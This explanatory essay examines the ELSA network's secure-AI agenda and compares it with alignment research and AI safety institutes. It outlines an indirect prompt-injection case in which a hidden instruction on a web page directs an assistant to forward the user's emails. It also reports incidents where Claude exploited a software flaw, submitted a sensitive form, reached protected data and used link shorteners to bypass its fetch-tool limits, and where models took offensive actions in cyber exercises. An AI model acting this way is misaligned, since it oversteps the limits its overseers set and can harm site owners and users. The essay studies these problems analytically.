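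This is a strong answer on practicality. The committee also shared some of ELSA's concern about legitimacy. It warned that officials without technical knowledge could come to depend on a small circle of private experts, and recommended publishing proposed standards for consultation. That would help, although consultation is most useful to organisations with the resources to respond.

The evidence mostly supports ELSA's doubts about how effective standards are. Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, told the inquiry that AI had no tests comparable to even the first stage of a drug trial. ELSA similarly said that testing of self-driving cars can't cover every traffic situation, and it thought there might be no universal measure of whether people can understand a model. Standards can usefully require companies to keep records, monitor their products and report failures,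 but they can't certify a property that nobody knows how to measure. ELSA's doubts therefore justify caution about what a certificate shows, but they don't justify abandoning standards, at least until regulators have the staff to do the work themselves.

The doubts don't seem to have changed the law. ELSA published the agenda in November 2023, too late to matter much, because the EU's negotiators reached their initial agreement on the Act the next month. The agenda also contained no alternative, though ELSA promised to study ways of securing the quality of AI services and to take its findings to policymakers. None of the six items on Angelov's list is about standards or certification, which suggests that this work had a low priority or went badly, though the list may be incomplete.

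ELSA's members helped to write a standard on explainable AI for the IEEE, an international association of engineers. The agenda mentions this work and then calls the effectiveness of such mechanisms "unknown and unproven". There is still a case for taking part, since it is better to have independent researchers involved if private bodies are going to write the rules anyway. However, their involvement also makes the process look more legitimate, whether or not they influence the rules.

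### One postdoc's policy workload

ELSIS, ELSA's German-funded successor, plans to give policy advice more systematically. CISPA's job advertisement for a *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI-Based Technology Forecasting, Foresight & Trustworthy AI Policy* calls for at least four policy briefs or technical position papers. Suggested subjects include evaluation methods, robustness checks, risk assessment for general-purpose models, and human oversight. The researcher will also contribute to the work of standards, certification and accreditation bodies, which are part of the system that ELSA doubted.

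In the advertisement, CISPA promises "structured exchanges" with the AI Office, the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it under the AI Act, Germany's AI safety institute and the country's Federal Office for Information Security. These would be regular contacts, unlike ELSA's occasional talks. But CISPA also describes the contact with the AI Office, the panel and the German institute as "indirect engagement", so it is unclear how close the relationship will be.

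The same person is to write a new research agenda for secure AI by the project's twelfth month and update it every year, after consulting companies, public authorities and civil society. They will also run two rounds of forecasting with experts across the network, using AI to gather evidence and help the experts reach a consensus, and publish reports in months 24 and 36. This is a lot of work for one postdoc, even with help from the network. The briefs would be the easiest part to trace if CISPA published them with their dates, authors and recipients, which are missing from Angelov's list.

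## ELSA's idea of safety beside alignment research and AI safety institutes

ELSA explained what it meant by safe AI in its August 2023 agenda, which ELSIS's postdoc is supposed to replace. The idea came largely from computer security, where researchers assume that somebody will attack a system, specify what the attacker can do, and try to prove that the attack will fail. Alignment researchers worry more about what the system will do when nobody is attacking it. AI safety institutes have to worry about both, and some can test models before they are released to the public.

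### The case for proofs

ELSA's argument runs roughly like this:

1. Machine-learning researchers usually measure how well a system does on average. Once people rely on the system, attackers will look for its worst case, which can be far worse than the average.
2. A defence that somebody found by trial and error may fall to the next attack. The defender patches it, the attackers try again, and nobody can promise that the system will stay safe.
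3. A proof can end this arms race for a whole class of attacks. But nobody can prove that an attack will fail without first stating what the attacker can do, so the threat model has to come first.
4. Testing can't replace proof, because no number of tests covers every case.

ELSA concluded that researchers should aim for proofs wherever possible. It pointed to certified robustness, to differential privacy, and to methods of federated learning that still work when a certain number of participants send false updates.

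The second step looks right, since attackers broke all 44 defences in the competition that ELSA helped to fund. The third step works best for privacy, because differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn even with unlimited computing power and methods not yet invented. It works less well for images, where an attacker can make a bigger change than the proof covers.

ELSA acknowledged the limits of its approach. It wrote that formal guarantees are "not a silver bullet", since each one covers only the attacker in the threat model, and a real attacker may behave differently. Certification methods did not scale to complex networks. Stronger robustness or privacy usually makes a system worse at its main task, and desirable properties can also conflict with each other. For example, making a model more robust can make it less fair, and explaining its decisions can leak private data.

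Where no proof is available, ELSA recommended systematic testing, backup systems, monitoring and a plan for quick recovery. This is a large concession because the fallback applies to much of what people now use AI for, including chatbots, which run on very complex networks and accept almost any task.

### Six pages on language models

ELSA gave language models six of the agenda's 52 pages. It said that the larger debate about alignment and artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of what people can do) deserved attention too, but it chose to "focus on the imminent risks of the current technology".

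That was a reasonable choice in 2023. Companies were connecting chatbots to email and search engines, and ELSA's researchers had just helped show how attackers could exploit this. However, the risks that count as "imminent" change over time, and by 2026 AI companies were reporting that their models sometimes worked around restrictions without an attacker prompting them to.

An updated agenda could have dealt with this. When ELSA (2023) deposited version 1.0 of the agenda in a public archive, it promised constant updates, and Angelov's slides from April 2026 still list an update for 2025. ELLIS Freiburg's *What is ELSA?*, the network's summary of itself, describes the same three grand challenges and the same case study on language models as the 2023 version. ELSA seems never to have published a second version, so its written position on alignment didn't change, although it contributed to the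 AI Office's panel on loss of control.

### When a web page gives the orders

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page that contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's emails to a stranger. This is indirect prompt injection. In a security researcher's threat model, the attacker wants the emails and can put any text on the page, but can't change the model or its operator's instructions.

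Deciding what to prove is harder. Certified robustness depends on a limit to how much the attacker can change, and an attacker who writes a whole web page has no such limit. The size of a change to a text is also a poor guide to how much its meaning changes, since adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence.

The assistant should sometimes obey the page, for example when the user asks it to install a program by following the instructions on a website. So it would be a mistake to try to prove that it never does.

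The software around the model is a more promising target for guarantees. If an ordinary program disables email before the assistant reads a page, no text on that page can make the assistant send one, even if it fools the model. This is the kind of guarantee ELSA wanted, but it covers only actions the task doesn't need. The AgentDojo tests showed that the tools a task does need are sometimes enough for an attack. A page could also still trick the assistant into writing a false summary.

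ELSA also considered having a second model remove instructions from the page. If that model can follow instructions, the attacker may fool it as well. A simpler model may be harder to fool, but it can miss disguised instructions, such as encoded ones. A supervisor that never reads the page avoids being fooled by it and might catch some scams, but it can't tell whether the summary is accurate. ELSA found it hard to imagine a foolproof solution.

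### When nobody is attacking

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a different problem. Claude, the company's language model, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It also submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data protected by a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool.

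Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal, but some of the websites belonged to American government agencies, and the company briefed the White House. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

These cases have no outside attacker to put in a threat model. Some alignment researchers put the AI itself in that role, an approach called "AI control". They ask what the model could do with its tools if it were trying to cause harm, then design safeguards that would still work.

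The link-shortening case suits this approach well. Engineers can give the fetching tool a list of approved sites and have a program check every address against it, including the destination of a shortened link. The requirement that no request reach an unlisted site is precise, and engineers could in principle prove that the program meets it.

The form is a harder case because an assistant that can use websites will need to fill in forms. Claude's mistake was submitting a sensitive one. Proving that a model never makes this mistake would require a mathematical definition of what its users want, and finding that definition is a large part of the alignment problem. ELSA's methods can limit the damage from a model's bad judgement, but they can't certify that its judgement is good.

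Cutting off the live web prevents all four kinds of action on real websites, but it also keeps the company from seeing how Claude behaves there. ELSA's warning that guarantees reduce performance therefore applies here too.

These incidents are weak evidence that Claude has aims of its own. In September, Anthropic had assessed more serious incidents, in which its models took offensive actions during cybersecurity exercises. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely and still took offensive actions. But the models never strayed from the exercises they were given, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid what they had done. This looks more like excessive persistence at an assigned task than a secret plan.

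Agentic misalignment, Anthropic's term for a model acting on its own motivation against the user's instructions, is closer to the classic worry. The model might, for example, protect another model or steer a human colleague. In Anthropic's earlier tests, leading models took harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. The company has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests.

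### What each field thinks the other is missing

Part of the disagreement is about who gets to use the word "safety". In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed the research literature and found much work on practical problems with current systems, including robustness to attack. They argue that tying AI safety too closely to existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity, excludes researchers who approach the field differently. By their standard, ELSA was clearly doing AI safety. That seems right, but a research programme can do AI safety work and still leave out a large part of the field.

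Even if ELSA obtained every proof it hoped for, an alignment researcher could still worry, because an assistant that no web page can hijack may submit the wrong form anyway. ELSA's best reply is its research programme on human agency and oversight. According to the agenda, nobody can call AI "safe and secure" until people understand the models well enough to oversee them. Today's language models almost certainly fail this demanding standard, but ELSA's methods were far from providing the understanding it requires. Certified explanations can show which pixels mattered to an image classifier, but finding out what an agent is trying to achieve is a very different task.

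Security researchers have an equally good complaint about alignment, which is that its training methods can leave models open to attack. Companies commonly train models with human feedback, using people's ratings to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. ELSA compared the resulting defence to whack-a-mole, in which developers fix one successful attack and another appears. It also cited Wolf and colleagues (2023), who proved that, under certain assumptions, if training makes a bad behaviour rarer without removing it completely, some prompt can still bring it out.

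Alignment researchers can reply that the existence of such a prompt doesn't mean that anybody will come across it. This reply is weaker when somebody is looking for one. Suppose that better training reduces the rate at which a model does something harmful from one task in 10,000 to one in a million. The model is now a hundred times safer when nobody is attacking it, but the training may make little difference against an attacker, who only has to find a working prompt once and can then reuse it.

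This difference between average and worst cases explains much of the disagreement, but it matters less as models become more capable, because a model can search for the worst cases itself. An agent that keeps trying routes until it gets past a restriction tests that restriction much as an attacker would, so even rare gaps become important. Security methods should therefore become more useful to alignment researchers over time, although they can't be used to decide what goals a model should have.

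### Written arguments in place of proofs

Alignment researchers have already borrowed some habits from security researchers. Anthropic (2025) published a pilot risk report arguing that its models from that summer posed no significant risk of sabotage, which it defined as autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The company stated which threats it was considering and excluded those that centrally involve people deliberately causing harm. ELSA had made nearly the opposite choice in 2023, when it concentrated on attackers and set alignment aside.

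OpenAI has moved towards safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments about risk already used in other safety-critical industries. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to document safety before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI models develop unexpected complexities as they become more capable, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

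OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out several layers of protection. The company confines models to closed test environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them when staff use them, and adds protections against misuse after release. The document also covers how OpenAI responds to and discloses incidents.

A safety case is weaker than a proof but covers more. It can combine a proof that a closed environment blocks certain connections with test results on how the model behaves inside it. ELSA's fallback for systems without proofs was a similar mixture, so the two fields have arrived at roughly the same approach, though it was ELSA's second choice. The similarity doesn't show that ELSA influenced OpenAI, since engineers in other industries had used safety cases long before.

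ELSA would probably object that outsiders can't check the argument properly. In the agenda, it cited cryptography as an example to follow, because cryptographers publish their algorithms and let others try to break them. It complained that the companies behind large language models were not open enough for this. A company that both writes and approves its own safety case has a conflict of interest. An outside examiner needs access to the model, preferably before release. Some government institutes have that access, but ELSA, as a network, apparently did not.

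### Who can test the models

The table compares ELSA with four government bodies. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the American standards agency NIST.

| Body | Main task | Access to models | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELSA | Research and advice | Mostly public models and products | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Testing advanced models, and research | Includes unreleased models, by agreement | None |
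| CAISI | Testing and voluntary standards | Includes unreleased models, by agreement | None |
| AI Office | Overseeing general-purpose models under the AI Act | Can demand access to models on the EU market | Orders and fines, through the Commission |
| German institute | Technical advice to the government | Depends on developers' cooperation | None |

The British institute comes closest to combining the two ideas of safety. In the debate *Superintelligent AI* (Hansard, 2026), the minister Baroness Lloyd said the institute had tested more than 30 models, working closely with AI companies. It works with Britain's security agencies on misuse and also tracks abilities that could help AI evade human control.

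The institute supports a consortium that is distributing £15 million for alignment research, more than ELSA's entire budget of €10 million. That is a small part of Britain's spending, which includes the £100 million the government put into the taskforce that became the institute.

The British institute depends on companies' goodwill for access. Because a company can refuse, the institute has a reason to be careful about criticising it in public. CAISI has much the same problem.

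The AI Office, by contrast, has legal powers behind its work. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate models, order their withdrawal from the market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. In the Act's 2024 text, the power to fine these developers starts in August 2026, the month ELSA's grant ended. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists.

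Europe still seems short of people who can do the testing. In *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism, November 2026), the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers call for more capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop it. Some of this work has begun elsewhere in the EU. *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's research centre are testing Chinese models alongside American and European ones.

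The AI Office has also turned to contractors. Capgemini (2026), a French consultancy, announced on 5 November that the Commission had chosen it to lead a consortium on AI safety and the cyber risks of advanced models. The consortium also includes the consulting firm Wavestone and LNE, France's national measurement and testing laboratory (Woollacott, 2026).

None of the three appears to have belonged to ELSA. ELLIS Freiburg lists Nvidia, Valeo, PAL, Leonardo, Pluribus One and Yooz as the company partners in ELSA's six application areas. The fifteen members that joined in 2025 were universities and research institutions with ties to ELLIS.

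The absence is telling because the work is close to ELSA's speciality. According to Woollacott, Capgemini will model the risks of AI-assisted attacks, build evaluation tools, design ways to check that developers comply with the law, and carry out assessments at the AI Office's request. ELSA had studied AI's effect on cyber risk with SaferAI. But it pays for only about one post each for most of its members, so it can't easily promise assessments on demand, and its members may not have bid. The consortium will still need good tests, so academic researchers could contribute indirectly.

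Germany now has a small AI safety institute. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a decision by the country's National Security Council on 8 June 2026. The government formally announced the institute on 31 August, the last day of ELSA's grant. For now it is a "virtual" institution that draws on existing capacity at the Federal Office for Information Security, which covers security, and the Federal Network Agency, which covers safety. The government has not settled the institute's permanent legal form, financial freedom or exact scope.

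The institute will not regulate anyone. Pralle and colleagues report that interest groups want it to be clearly separate from the two agencies, so that AI developers will trust it enough to cooperate. That concern is sensible, because the institute can't compel developers to hand over a model.

ELSIS may find it easier to influence this institute than ELSA found it to influence the AI Office. According to CISPA, the Federal Office for Information Security had already responded to the prompt-injection paper, and the council's decision seems to have been mainly about cybersecurity. However, the proposals that Pralle and colleagues describe would extend the institute's work to loss of control and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and the 2023 agenda would be of little help with those.
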